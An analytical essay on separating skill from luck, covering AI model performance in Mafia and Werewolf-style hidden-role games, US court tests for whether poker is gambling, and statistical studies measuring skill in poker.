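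The baseline therefore helps interpret results in games without information roles. If the mafia win more often than the baseline, the town would have done better to ignore the conversation and eliminate players at random. Something misled the town, possibly its own bad reasoning. If the mafia win less often, they gave themselves away somehow, and the town benefited from listening.

### What a detective changes

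The town has reason to listen to a detective or Seer, so wolves have reason to impersonate one. Wang simulated games in which the villagers believe the Seer and no one else may claim the role. With five villagers, one Seer and two wolves, the town wins 47% of games if the Seer reveals everything in the second round. Without a Seer, the town would win only 23% of games with eight players, two of them wolves.

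But the Seer helps only if the other players act on the report. Wang notes that everybody ignoring the Seer is also an equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by being the only one to change strategy. Much of the town's advantage therefore depends on whom the players believe, and a good liar can reduce it.

Braverman and colleagues showed that in large games with just one detective, the mafia need a fixed share of all the players for an even game. Without a detective, they need only a number proportional to the square root of the total. The detective's most valuable discoveries are the innocent players. In the paper's strategy, the detective secretly sends a list of cleared citizens to everyone on it, then asks the town to eliminate him, which proves that he was telling the truth. The cleared citizens can then coordinate in secret, as the mafia do.

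Brand (2026), in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, found the first provably optimal strategies for a game with a detective, though only for one mafioso and one detective. The town uses cryptography to let the detective guide the vote anonymously. In the five-player game, this cuts the mafioso's chance of winning from 8/15 to 1/6. The town never votes out the detective, so the mafioso survives the first vote with probability 3/4. That night the mafioso has a 1/3 chance of picking the detective from the three other players, and is certain to be caught if the detective lives. If the detective dies, the mafioso survives the last vote with probability 2/3.

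AI models talking in plain language have no such tools, so 1/6 is hardly a realistic target for them. Still, a game with a detective has two reference points, the mafia's win rate against random votes and its win rate against a perfectly organised town. A mafia that wins 40% of these five-player games falls below the first but far above the second. We can't tell whether 40% reflects good deception without knowing how well the town used its detective.

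Brand also found that a town allowed to skip a vote should sometimes do so. With four players, one mafioso and no detective, the mafioso has a 3/4 chance of winning if the town votes immediately, but only 2/3 if it waits until three players are left. The win rate expected without skill is therefore different on a leaderboard that makes elimination optional than on one that requires it.

### Balancing the roles

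Designers usually balance a game by adjusting the roster and checking who wins. Bailis and colleagues at Google built Werewolf Arena in 2024 with two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four villagers. They tested its balance by having each of six models play against copies of itself. With five of the models, each side had between 40% and 60% of the wins, and the researchers concluded that neither role had an inherent advantage.

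Each model played only five of these games, so "40–60%" means that the villagers won two or three. The five models' 25 games are decent evidence that the game isn't badly lopsided, but the standard error is about 10 points. Five games are very little evidence about any single model. The balance also depends on the players. With random exiles and no use of the special roles, the wolves would win 77% of games with this roster, so the models' villagers must have made up the difference by talking, using the Seer and Doctor, or spotting clumsy wolves. Models that lie better could raise the wolves' win rate with the same roster.

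Bailis and colleagues also simulated games without discussion, and the villagers won only 1.2% of them. Random exiles would give the villagers a 23% win rate, but Werewolf Arena requires a majority to exile anyone, and players voting independently at random seldom agree. Agreeing to choose exiles by lot would therefore raise the villagers' win rate by more than 20 percentage points.

In a second simulation, the Seer announced every wolf it found and everyone believed it. Bailis and colleagues report that the villagers won 100% of these games, but their published pseudo-code can't produce that result. In that code, the wolves kill at random, so they would remove the Seer on the first night in about 15% of games, and the villagers would almost always lose those games.

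### Adding a third faction

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who belongs to neither side and wins only if the others vote him out. The other nine players are two wolves, six villagers and a Doctor. If every day ended in a random exile and the Doctor had no effect, the wolves would win 58% of games, the Jester 23% and the villagers 19%. With another villager in the Jester's place, the wolves would win 70%, so the Jester lowers their no-skill baseline by 12 points.

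Mittal ran 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, with copies of one model playing every role in each game. The Jester won 55%, the villagers 37% and the wolves 8%. Each model played only ten games per condition, so the separate results are imprecise, but five wolf wins in 60 games is far below the 58% expected without skill. The real baseline is probably higher, because an exile needed a majority and a day without an exile helps the wolves.

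Wolves can lose for reasons other than poor lying. In 13 of GPT-4.1's 20 games, they helped vote out the Jester on the first day and lost immediately, even though their instructions warned them about him. They had failed to work out what a third player wanted, but a leaderboard that counted only wolf wins would have treated these losses as weak deception.

When Mittal removed the Jester, GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games, compared with a baseline of 30%. GPT-4.1 also played the wolves, and they may have been easy to catch, but Mittal treats the result as perfect play by the villagers.

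The main games may also have been unfair, because the same player name always belonged to the Jester within each set of ten. In half the sets, the Jester could read lessons from earlier games, and this seemed to lower GPT-4.1's win rate from 70% to 60%. When Mittal shuffled the roles and played about 30 games per condition, the lessons raised it from 63% to 93%. Mittal attributes the reversal to removing the clue in the names, but it could also be largely luck, since the original 10-point drop had a standard error of about 21 points.

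## How courts decide whether skill or chance predominates

American courts have argued for more than a century about how much of a game's result comes from skill and how much from luck, often in cases about poker. Generally, a game is gambling if players stake something of value for a prize and chance determines who wins it. The stake and the prize are usually obvious, so whether hosting a poker night is a crime can depend on how a judge compares luck with skill.

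### Three tests for chance

Burke (2020), writing for the Illinois Supreme Court in *Dew-Becker v. Wu*, set out the three tests that courts use. Under the any chance test, a game is gambling if luck plays any part in it. Under the material element test, it is gambling if luck affects the outcome to a material degree, even when skill matters more. Under the dominant factor test, also known as predominance, it is gambling only if luck matters more than skill.

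The tests call for different evidence. Under the any chance test, a prosecutor only has to point to one random event, and no statistics could help the defence. Even chess would fail if the players drew lots for the white pieces, which is why Burke called the any chance test no test at all. Every hidden-role game would also fail, because the roles are dealt at random.

The material element test requires evidence that luck has more than an incidental effect, but nobody has defined how much more. A New Jersey court ruled in 1982 that backgammon was gambling because of the dice. Harwood (2024) argues in the law review note *Better Good Than Lucky* that poker is a game of skill, and points out that Scrabble might count as gambling too, since players draw their letters blindly.

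Deciding whether skill predominates over chance requires estimating how much each contributes. The usual threshold is 50%, so a game that is 51% skill should pass. Harwood describes this as by far the most common standard in American courts, though many judges who apply it never try to measure either one.

The choice of test can decide a case. In daily fantasy sports, contestants pick a team of real athletes and score points based on how those athletes perform in that day's games. In February 2020, a New York appeals court applied the material element test and held that this was gambling. Ten weeks later, the Illinois court applied the predominance test and held that it was not. Dreyer (2020) warned in *Daily Fantasy Sports Decisions Risk Clouding Legal Landscape* that the two rulings left the status of other paid contests, including esports, unclear. In 2022, New York's highest court applied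 the predominance test and upheld the state's law allowing fantasy sports.

Some judges would rather not compare skill and luck. Three of the seven judges in that New York case wanted to ask what people had regarded as gambling in 1894, when the state put its ban into the constitution. South Carolina's supreme court had already rejected the comparison in *Town of Mount Pleasant v. Chimento* (2012). Police had raided a weekly home poker game in 2006, and five players fought the charges. The trial judge found overwhelming evidence that Texas Hold'em is a game of skill, but convicted them because the state had never clearly adopted the predominance test. A second judge overturned the convictions, and the supreme court restored them. It held that the test is whether people bet something of value on the result, so no measurement of skill could have helped the players.

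### Defeat at the turn of a card

Even judges who accept the predominance test disagree about what it means. In Pennsylvania, police charged two people over Texas Hold'em games in a garage, with bets of a dollar or two. In this form of poker, each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. A player wins by having the best hand at the end or by betting until everyone else gives up. Both sides agreed that the case depended on whether chance predominated. The trial judge consulted books and studies and decided that skill predominated.

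Freedberg (2010) reversed that decision in *Com. v. Dent*, writing for a two-to-one majority. He accepted that skill can determine the outcome of a poker game, but held that chance predominates because players are "still subject to defeat at the turn of the cards".

Freedberg relied heavily on *Joker Club v. Hardin*, a 2007 North Carolina case. Four witnesses testified that poker was a game of skill. For the other side, a law enforcement officer described a televised hand in which a player with a 91% chance of winning lost. All the witnesses seemed to agree that chance might predominate in a single hand, but that the best players would come out ahead over a long game. The poker club's lawyer compared this to golf, where an amateur might beat Tiger Woods on one hole but not over 18. The court rejected the comparison because golfers all face the same course, while poker players are dealt unequal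 cards that skill cannot change.

Harwood calls this a qualitative reading of predominance. The judges asked whether skill can override chance, not which of the two contributes more. Win rates are irrelevant on this reading, because even a player who won 99% of the time could still lose on the turn of a card. That makes it hard to distinguish from the any-chance test. The North Carolina judges were right that a single deal is unequal, but over thousands of hands each player gets roughly the same share of aces.

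The dissenting judge in *Dent*, Robert Colville, objected that the prosecution had offered no evidence that chance predominates. Its only witness was an undercover state trooper, who said that an "idiot" might get lucky but that knowing the game would help over time. This testimony is consistent with either skill or chance predominating. The majority relied on rulings from other states, some a century old, in place of evidence.

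In later Pennsylvania cases about gaming machines, judges heard expert testimony. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Court* (2015) that the same appeals court upheld a ruling that certain modified poker machines were games of skill, after several days of testimony by "dueling experts". But Leadbetter (2020) affirmed a ruling, also based on expert testimony, that different machines were illegal gambling devices. It still cited *Dent*.

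### One hand, one night or a year

The most detailed courtroom argument about measuring skill took place in *United States v. Dicristina* (Weinstein, 2012). Lawrence DiCristina ran Texas Hold'em games in a Staten Island warehouse and kept 5% of each pot. Federal prosecutors charged him with operating an illegal gambling business. The court heard two experts on whether skill predominates in poker. Randal Heeb, an economist and tournament player, testified for the defence, using records of 415 million online hands. David DeRosa, an econometrician with no experience of poker, testified for the government.

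DeRosa argued that a single hand was the right unit for weighing skill against chance, because a poker player can leave at any time. The prosecution had already given Heeb an example. A weak player bets everything on a seven and a deuce, about the worst possible starting hand, and a strong player calls with two aces. The weak player wins about one time in eight, and can then take the money and go home. Heeb replied that baseball involves skill on every pitch, but nobody could prove it from one pitch or even one game.

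To put a number on skill, Heeb imagined that it decides a share S of contests and chance decides the rest. The better player always wins when skill decides and wins half the time when chance does. The better player's overall win rate, W, is then

W = S + (1 − S)/2 = 0.5 + 0.5S

Solving this for S gives S = 2W − 1. Skill predominates (S is above 50%) if the better player wins more than 75% of the time.

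Heeb compared the more skilled half of the players with the less skilled half. After 240 hands, or about eight hours of live play, 76% of the better players were ahead, which makes the skill share 52%. A better player's average lead grows in proportion to the number of hands, while the typical swing from luck grows only with its square root. The first two rows below are rough estimates for shorter sessions, based on this relationship and Heeb's figures. The other rows use Heeb's figures directly.

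| Hands | Live play | Better players ahead | Skill share (2W − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 hour | about 60% | about 20% |
| 120 | 4 hours | about 69% | about 38% |
| 240 | 8 hours | 76% | 52% |
| 880 | 29 hours | 90% | 80% |
| 1,399 | 47 hours | 95% | 90% |

By this measure, players are in a game of chance if they play for four hours and a game of skill if they play for eight, even though the cards, the rules and their abilities don't change.

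The skill share also depends on who is playing. When Heeb compared the top 10% of players with the bottom 30%, in a game with higher stakes, 88% of the better players were ahead after 240 hands. That raises the share from 52% to 76%. Two equally good players would each win half the time, so the share would be zero, however much skill both used. Washington's supreme court remarked in 1971 that the importance of chance in a card game may depend on how evenly matched the players are.

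### The trouble with the long run

If a game is judged over enough rounds, almost any game in which one player has an edge becomes a game of skill. When one player has a 51% chance of winning each round, Heeb's formula gives a skill share of 2% for a single round. Over 10,000 rounds of the same game, that player will finish ahead about 98% of the time, and the skill share rises to about 95%.

An edge can come from the rules rather than from skill. Roulette's rules favour the casino, so it is almost certain to be ahead after enough bets.

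Heeb answered that poker is a game of skill even on one hand, and that more hands only make this easier to prove. This is a good argument that skill is present but a poor one that it predominates, because in his own formula the skill share grows with the number of hands. Playing many hands helps prove that an edge exists, but not that it outweighs luck in a given session.

A better reply to the objection is that skill should be measured over the number of hands people actually play. Heeb proposed benchmarks of 240 hands for an evening among friends, 300 for a day of a tournament, 900 for a three-day event and 3,000 for the main event of the World Series of Poker. By his figures, skill predominates at all four, though only barely at 240 hands.

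Harwood adds that looking at a single hand makes no sense for tournaments. Tournament chips have no cash value, and players win prizes by outlasting others, so nobody can win one lucky hand and leave with the money. DeRosa's argument is stronger for cash games like DiCristina's, where people can leave when they like. DeRosa also claimed that the average player never reaches 1,399 hands, but had no independent evidence.

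How long people actually play narrows the choice of how many hands to consider, but doesn't settle it. If the Staten Island sessions lasted eight hours, a regular who came twice a week would pass 1,399 hands in about three weeks. Someone who dropped in for an hour and never returned would play about 30. The game would then be one of skill for the regular and one of chance for the visitor, even though they played against each other at the same table, and a court has to give one answer for both.

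### What became of the DiCristina finding

Weinstein found that skill predominates in poker and threw out DiCristina's conviction in August 2012. A year later, in *United States v. DiCristina* (2013), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed his decision and ordered him to reinstate the jury's verdict.

The appeals court reversed because of how Weinstein had read the federal statute, not because of the statistics. He had read it as covering only games in which chance predominates. The court held that a gambling business is illegal under the statute if it breaks state law, involves at least five people, and either runs for more than 30 days or takes in $2,000 in a day. Nobody disputed that poker for money was gambling under New York law, so the court called the question of skill "inapposite to this appeal".

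The appeals court therefore neither upheld nor rejected the finding that skill predominates in poker. The law firm Hinckley Allen argues that lawyers can still use Weinstein's analysis in states that apply the predominance test, because the appeals court cast no doubt on the expert testimony. Harwood treats Weinstein's opinion as the model for applying the test properly. But because the ruling was overturned, the opinion is persuasive only as an argument.

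### Research that nobody had questioned

*Dew-Becker v. Wu* began with a fantasy basketball contest in April 2016. Colin Dew-Becker and Andrew Wu each paid $109 to enter, and Wu won 221.1 points to 96.3. Dew-Becker sued to get $100 back under an Illinois law that lets people recover gambling losses, so he could win only if the contest was gambling.

Burke's majority opinion adopted the predominance test and held that the contest was not gambling. It relied mainly on three recent peer-reviewed studies, one of which concluded that skill is always the dominant factor in two-player basketball contests of this kind. The opinion doesn't discuss how many contests it takes for skill to predominate, although Dew-Becker and Wu's case involved only one.

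Justice Lloyd Karmeier dissented. He objected first that the studies were not in the trial record or in either side's briefs, so nobody had been able to question their authors. The majority hadn't examined the studies' validity either.

In the DiCristina hearings, Heeb presented a chart of the ten biggest winners and ten biggest losers over a year, whose fortunes seemed to rise or fall steadily. DeRosa then simulated 1,000 people who each tossed a coin 100,000 times, and the luckiest and unluckiest produced a very similar chart. In response, Heeb went back to his data and showed that the poker winners tended to keep winning on new hands after he had identified them, while the winning coin tossers did not. This made his case much stronger. No one challenged the studies in *Dew-Becker* this way in court.

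Karmeier's second objection was that data from many rounds can show, at most, that skill is involved. He preferred the qualitative approach and asked whether contestants can overcome bad luck by their own efforts. A runner who falls behind can speed up, but someone who has bet on the race can only watch. Fantasy contestants are like the bettor once the games begin, so he considered their contest a game of chance. His test identifies a real difference between running and betting, but it doesn't measure skill. A person who consistently picks better teams is more skilled at picking teams, even if they use all of that skill before the first game starts.

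### From classifying games to comparing players

Although courts classify games and leaderboards rank players, some of the legal argument applies to both. A claim about skill has to specify the length of play and the opponents, or numbers from the same game can support opposite conclusions. In Patel's Clocktower ratings, for example, Astra's predicted win rate against Opus 4.6 is 92%, which gives a skill share of 84% for a single game by Heeb's formula, so skill predominates. Opus 4.6's predicted win rate against GPT-5.4 is about 70%, which gives a skill share of only 40%, so chance predominates. "Skill" here covers everything that helps a model win.

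DeRosa's coin-tosser example applies equally to AI models, since a leader such as Kimi K2.6 on Clocktower Radio may owe its place partly to luck. An evaluator can apply Heeb's check by seeing whether the leader keeps winning in new games.

The 50% threshold has no special importance for ranking models. If one model wins 55% of its games against another, the skill share is only 10%, and a judge would call the match-up a game of chance. With enough games, an evaluator could still establish which model is stronger. The objection to relying on long-run results also mostly disappears, because an evaluator wants luck to average out. But more games make the order more certain without widening the gap between the models, so the evaluator should also report the expected margin in a single game.

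The largest difference is that courts treat skill as one quantity, which includes calculating odds, choosing when to fold and bluffing. Bluffing is the part of poker closest to deception in Mafia, and the two sides in DiCristina's case disagreed about whether it was a skill. Heeb presented it as one of the central skills of poker, while the government argued that a player who folds is reacting to chance events, or to other players' reactions to them, which the bluffer can't control. By that reasoning, every successful lie would be luck, because a liar never controls what the listener believes. But a good liar can make belief more likely, and over many attempts that counts as skill.

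A court that accepted this would still have no reason to measure bluffing separately. It could rule that Mafia is a game of skill even if the best players won entirely by keeping track of the votes.

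## How poker studies measured skill

Heeb's testimony was one of several attempts to measure skill in poker. *Luck and the Law* (Getty, Li and colleagues, 2018) repeats four questions that the economists Levitt, Miles and Rosenfield proposed for recognising a game of pure chance. They are whether players have different expected results, whether anything known about players beforehand predicts who will win, whether players' decisions change what they win, and whether past winners keep winning. A yes to any of these rules out pure chance. But the answers don't measure how much skill matters compared with luck, which is what the poker studies disagree about.

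### Do winners keep winning?

Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (*Beyond Chance?*, 2014) tested whether past winners keep winning, using a year of No Limit Texas Hold'em records from a large online site. The records cover 76.9 million hands and 611,484 players. They measured winnings in big blinds (the compulsory bet that sets the stakes at a table) so they could combine games with different stakes. They also added back the site's commission.

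They ranked the 36,570 players who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, then followed them through the next six. If poker were pure chance, about 10% of the players in the top tenth would land there again. In fact 13.6% did, but almost as many, 12.3%, fell to the bottom tenth. The trouble was that players who bet wildly or played relatively few hands tend to have extreme averages, good or bad. So the researchers divided each player's average by its standard error:

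score = average winnings per hand / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the player's winnings per hand and n is the number of hands. With this score, 20.7% of the top tenth stayed there and 5.4% fell to the bottom. Of the top 1%, 11.4% stayed there, about eleven times the rate expected by chance.

Individual players' past scores explained only 4.9% of the variation in their later scores. The researchers then pooled the players into 100 groups of similar rank, so that each group had at least a million hands on average in each half of the year. Past scores then explained 80% of the variation, because pooling averaged out much of the luck without changing the players' skill.

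The researchers used the same rule as Heeb, that skill dominates if the better player is ahead more than 75% of the time. They estimated how often this happens after h hands by drawing h hands at random from the later results of the best 1% of players and another h from those of the worst 1%, then comparing the totals. They repeated this 25,000 times for each h. The better players were ahead in 57% of comparisons at 100 hands, 71% at 1,000 and 75% at 1,471, which the researchers round to 1,500. Playing 1,500 hands at a single online table takes 19 to 25 hours.

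A simple formula reproduces these results. If the better player gains d more per hand on average, and the difference between the two players' results has a standard deviation of σ per hand, the better player will be ahead 75% of the time after about

n = (0.674 × σ / d)² hands

The best and worst 1% of players differed by 0.212 big blinds per hand, and the simulated results imply a standard deviation (σ) of about 12. Because the difference (d) is squared, players half as far apart need four times as many hands. The best and worst 10% differed by only about 0.10 big blinds per hand, and their threshold rose to 6,512 hands.

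The figure of 1,500 hands therefore applies to two very unequal players. It might be too high even for them, because each simulated player faced whoever was at the table, and a strong player would probably pull ahead of a weak one faster if they played each other directly. The figure could also be too low, because drawing the hands independently ignores any streaks in the results.

Most people in the data played far fewer than 1,500 hands. The average was 746 over the year, and the median was 71. By the formula above, even a player from the best 1% would be ahead of one from the worst 1% only about 56% of the time after 71 hands, a skill share of 12%. This gives some support to DeRosa's claim in the DiCristina case that the average player never reaches the point where skill predominates. The evidence isn't conclusive, because many of these players probably also played at stakes the records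 don't cover.

### Experts chosen in advance

Past winnings are a noisy way to identify good players. Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, instead asked whether players with an already strong reputation or record would win. They studied the 57 tournaments of the 2010 World Series of Poker in Las Vegas, the first year the series published complete lists of entrants. Before looking at the results, they classified 720 of the 32,496 entrants as highly skilled because each appeared on at least one of six lists: three published rankings, the rankings of a televised tour, the top money winners of the 2009 World Series, and everyone who had ever won a World Series event.

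The 720 skilled players earned a 30.5% return on their entry fees, while everyone else lost 15.6%. Much of this difference came from one tournament, the Main Event, which produced nearly three quarters of the skilled group's profit. Without it, the skilled players gained 9.8% and the others lost 13.8%.

Levitt and Miles call the difference in returns highly significant. But about 90% of entrants in a tournament win nothing and a few win enormous prizes, so even an average return over hundreds of players is imprecise. The spread of prizes in their data suggests a standard error of roughly 20 percentage points on the skilled group's return. The 46-point gap is then about two standard errors, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence.

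Some of the lists were also much better than others for identifying skilled players, and a past tournament win was a poor sign of current skill. Players from *Bluff* magazine's top 250 earned a 36.3% return, while past winners of World Series events lost 14.3%, hardly better than players on no list.

Levitt and Miles also compared pairs of players in the same tournament and found that a skilled player finished ahead of an unlisted one 54.9% of the time. They could only compare pairs in which at least one player won prize money, because the organisers didn't publish the order in which the rest went out. They set this result beside Major League Baseball, where teams that had made the previous season's playoffs won 55.7% of their games against teams that hadn't. Since people generally regard baseball as a game of skill, Levitt and Miles suggest that poker should count as one too.

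By Heeb's formula, though, the skill share is about 10% for a poker tournament and 11% for a baseball game, so both would be games of chance. This comparison weakens the case for the 75% rule as much as it supports calling poker a game of skill. A contest can require a lot of skill and still be hard to predict when the competitors are close in ability.

In an earlier study, Croson, Fishman and Pope looked only at players who reached the last 18 of a major tournament. They found that good finishes predicted later ones about as well as they do in professional golf. Levitt and Miles object that bold players could look skilled in such data even if they aren't. Bold players are eliminated early more often, but those who survive reach the last 18 with more chips and finish higher. Because the data include only the survivors, the early eliminations don't count against bold players. AI leaderboards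 would have the same problem if they dropped the games in which a model failed early.

### A score built from playing style

Heeb identified good players by how they played. Bates White, the consulting firm where he was a partner, reports that the 415 million online hands he analyzed included every player's hidden cards. He first showed that successful players did better than others with virtually every starting hand, so better starting cards alone couldn't explain their success.

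For half of the players, he then estimated how hundreds of features of playing style, such as how often someone bet aggressively, related to winnings. He used these relationships to predict the skill of the other half. The court heard that the players with higher predicted skill pulled ahead quickly.

Potter van Loon and colleagues point out a flaw in this analysis. Heeb used different players to build his score and to test it, but he measured each player's style and winnings over the same hands. A player who gets unusually good cards for a few hundred hands will bet more aggressively, which raises the skill score, and will also win more money. Because luck can produce both the apparent skill and the winnings, the analysis would tend to find that skill predominates sooner than it really does.

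The thresholds from the two studies are very far apart:

| Players compared | How the researchers ranked them | Hands until the better side is ahead 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Better and worse half | Heeb's style score | just under 240 |
| Best and worst 1% | Past winnings divided by their standard error | 1,471 |
| Best and worst 1% | Past average winnings | 2,139 |
| Best and worst 10% | Past winnings divided by their standard error | 6,512 |
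| Best and worst 10% | Past average winnings | 7,293 |

Heeb's two halves should be closer in ability than the best and worst tenths, so they should need more hands, but they needed less than a twentieth as many. Shared luck probably explains part of the gap. Part may also reflect a real advantage of measuring style, since hundreds of details about how someone plays could reveal more about skill than six months of noisy winnings. Measuring style on one set of hands and winnings on another would show how much each explanation contributes.

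Evaluators can easily make the same mistake with AI models. If they score how persuasive a model sounds in its games as werewolf and find that it wins more often when it scores higher, gullible villagers may have caused both the high scores and the wins.

### Sixty hands with fixed cards

All of these studies relied on luck averaging out. Meyer and colleagues at the University of Bremen instead tried to control luck by deciding in advance which cards each player would get. According to Neuroskeptic's *Is Poker A Game of Skill or Luck?* (2012), they seated 300 people at tables of six, each with three experts and three average players. Without telling the players, they gave one expert and one average player good cards, a second such pair middling cards, and the third pair bad cards. Each table played 60 hands.

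The cards largely determined who finished with the most money. The experts lost less than the others with bad cards but also won less with good ones, and on average they won no more. The researchers concluded that chance clearly dominates skill and that poker should count as gambling.

The main objection is that 60 hands are too few. In the online data, the best and worst tenths of players differed by about 10 big blinds per 100 hands, or 6 big blinds over 60 hands. One player's result typically swings by about 65 big blinds over the same stretch. Averaging over 150 experts and 150 average players reduces this variation, but the difference between the two groups would still have a standard error of nearly 8 big blinds, so a real skill gap of this size could easily have gone unnoticed. Over 600 hands, the gap would be 60 big blinds and the standard error about 24, so the gap would probably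 have shown up.

This calculation is a little unfair to the experiment, because fixing the cards removes some of the luck. But the gap between the groups may also have been smaller than assumed. Meyer and colleagues separated experts from average players at the median score on a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how much poker they played and how successful they thought they were. As Neuroskeptic notes, this measures enthusiasm and confidence more than skill.

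The conclusion that chance dominates also has a problem, because the researchers chose how good or bad the dealt cards were. If they had dealt more even hands, they would have measured a smaller effect of luck in the same game. An experiment like this can show whether skill makes a difference when the cards are equal, but not how skill compares with luck in ordinary play.

DeDonno and Detterman had avoided the questionnaire problem in an earlier experiment. They taught poker strategy to some students but not others, and the students they taught did better over hundreds of hands. Since the instruction changed how the students played, the experiment shows that players' decisions affect their results. But the students started as beginners, who have more to learn than regular players do.

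### Hands that end without a showdown

Another approach was to look at how hands end. In 2009 the software consultancy Cigital analysed 103 million hands of Texas Hold'em. In about three quarters of them, everyone but the winner folded before the showdown, the point at which the remaining players reveal their cards. In about half of the hands that did reach a showdown, someone who had folded would have had the best cards. Supporters of legal poker took this to mean that players' decisions determine the outcome more than the cards do.

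But players can make decisions without skill. If two players each tossed a coin in each of four betting rounds to decide whether to fold, only one hand in 256 would reach a showdown, yet neither player would have any skill. People also usually fold because they have bad cards, so their decisions depend partly on luck. The Cigital figures describe how hands end, and they would be much the same whether the same people kept winning or the winners changed at random. Measuring deception by how often a town votes out an innocent player has the same weakness.

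In *Distinguishing Luck from Skill through Statistical Simulation*, Guo, Khuu and colleagues (2019) make better use of what happens within a hand by tracking each player's equity, roughly the amount the player can expect to win from the current position. They count a change in equity as luck if it comes from dealing a card, and as skill if it comes from a betting decision.

This method works in poker because a computer can calculate the odds after each card, which nobody can do as exactly after each remark in Werewolf. Even in poker, credit for a decision is hard to assign. If a player bluffs and an opponent foolishly folds the better hand, the bluffer's equity jumps, but the gain may be due more to the opponent's mistake than to the bluffer's skill.

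### Beginners, experts and players who know the cards

Some researchers wanted an index that could place any game between pure chance and pure skill. Borm and van der Genugten (2001), in *On a relative measure of skill for games with chance elements*, developed one for Dutch gambling law, with sponsorship from Novomatic Holland, part of a gambling company. It compares the expected results of three imaginary players. The beginner has only just learned the rules. The optimal player plays as well as possible. The fictive player also knows in advance how the cards will fall. The index is

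skill level = L / (L + R)

The learning effect, L, is the optimal player's result minus the beginner's. The random effect, R, is the fictive player's result minus the optimal player's. In roulette nobody can learn to do better, so L and the skill level are both zero. Chess has no cards or dice to know about, so R is zero and the skill level is 1.

We can calculate the index for a small game of Mafia from Brand's results. In his game with one mafioso, one detective and three other townspeople, the town wins 7/15 of the time with random votes and 5/6 with optimal play. A town that knew the roles would always win. If beginners vote randomly, L is 5/6 − 7/15 = 11/30 and R is 1 − 5/6 = 1/6, so the skill level for the town is 11/16, or 69%. In the same game without a detective, random voting is the town's best strategy against a mafia that plays equally well, so L is zero and the game is pure chance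 for the town.

For poker, the index depends on which version people play. *Measuring Skill in More-Person Games with Applications to Poker*, a 2008 working paper by Hendrickx and colleagues, adapts the index for several players and classifies Straight Poker, a simplified version, as a game of skill. Potter van Loon and colleagues say that nobody can calculate the index accurately for No Limit Texas Hold'em, because the game has too many possible situations and depends too much on what players believe about one another.

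L also depends on the choice of beginner. It is large if the beginner plays at random and small if the beginner has read a few tips, and there is no obvious right choice.

The index has a further problem in hidden-role games because it treats hidden information as chance. When the mafia hide their roles better, even an excellent town wins less often and falls further short of a town that knows everything. This raises R and lowers the town's skill level, so the index would count good deception as luck.

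### Critical repetition frequency

Fiedler and Rock proposed in 2009 that researchers should report the number of repetitions at which skill begins to outweigh chance, which they called the critical repetition frequency. In its simplest form, it compares what a player can expect to win with the typical swing from luck. If a player wins μ per hand on average, with a standard deviation of σ, the expected winnings after n hands are nμ and the typical swing is σ√n. The two are equal at

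n = (σ / μ)²

Fiedler and Rock estimated that skill emerges in poker after roughly 1,000 hands. Neuroskeptic mentions a related analysis by Fiedler and Wilcke, which found a similar threshold but also found that most online players had played far fewer hands.

Counting the hands needed for skill to outweigh luck has an advantage over a yes-or-no verdict because it takes the length of play into account. But the count depends on what "outweigh" means. One definition requires the better player to be ahead 75% of the time. Another requires the expected lead to equal the typical swing, which puts the better player ahead about 84% of the time. For the best and worst 1% of players in Potter van Loon and colleagues' data, the first definition gives 1,471 hands and the second gives about 3,200. After 2,000 hands, these players are therefore in a game of skill by the first definition and a game of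 chance by the second.

### The spread of ratings

Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020) compared games by how far apart their players' Elo ratings are. The more a game depends on skill rather than luck, the more often the best players beat the worst, and the further apart their ratings end up.

Lambrecht (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker*, explains the procedure. After each match, a player's rating R changes to

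R + k × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the win probability that the Elo formula predicted, and k controls how much one match changes the rating. The researchers choose the k that gives the most accurate predictions for each game. They then calculate the standard deviation of the ratings of all players with at least 25 matches.

Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) reports a spread of more than 170 points for chess and no more than 30 for poker and the German card game skat. When the researchers simulated a half-luck game by replacing every other chess result with a coin toss, the spread fell to 45. Poker's spread is below that, so they concluded that poker depends mostly on luck. They also found that a poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent has about a 75% chance of leading after 100 games.

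Lambrecht applied the method to two-player online tournaments, where each match lasts until one player has all the chips. Omaha is a version of poker with four private cards instead of two. The fast tournaments start with a third as many chips and allow less time to think.

| Game | Spread of ratings | How often a top-1% player beats a bottom-1% player | Matches needed to lead with at least 75% probability |
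|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha, normal speed | 28.6 | 68.8% | 3 |
| Texas Hold'em, normal speed | 22.9 | 66.9% | 5 |
| Omaha, fast | 6.7 | 55.4% | 39 |
| Texas Hold'em, fast | 5.4 | 54.4% | 59 |
| Texas Hold'em, fast, high stakes | 4.8 | 54.1% | 67 |

Poker's place on the scale therefore depends on the format, and much more on the speed of play than on the choice between Texas Hold'em and Omaha. Lambrecht also tested a version with capped bets and found a spread of 55.8, above the half-luck benchmark, but fewer than 40 players had enough matches to be included.

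The ratings probably understate how much better the best players are, as the coin-toss version of chess suggests. A chess player who leads by 170 points wins about 73% of the time. If coin tosses replace half the games, that falls to about 61%, which corresponds to a lead of about 80 points, but the measured spread was only 45. This is probably because a small k gives the best predictions when results are noisy, so ratings move slowly and many players stay near their starting rating. In Lambrecht's normal-speed Texas Hold'em data, half of the regular players had 49 matches or fewer. The comparison between poker and half-luck chess may still hold, since both went through the same procedure, but it depends on how many games each player had.

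The spread in ratings, like Heeb's skill share, depends on who plays. Lambrecht suggests the high-stakes players had more similar ratings because less experienced players stay away from expensive games.

### Comparing two halves of a season

Getty and colleagues returned to the question of whether winners keep winning, this time for fantasy sports, and turned the answer into one number. For each player on the fantasy sports site FanDuel, they calculated the win rate in the first half of a season, P, and in the second half, Q. Their index is

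R* = 1 − B / A

A is the variance of (P + Q − 1)/√2, which is large when some players have much better overall records than others. B is the variance of (Q − P)/√2, which is large when individual players' records change between the two halves. Both variances give more weight to players with more games. If results are pure luck, A and B are about equal and R* is near 0. If skill alone decides results, records hardly change, so B is close to zero and R* is near 1.

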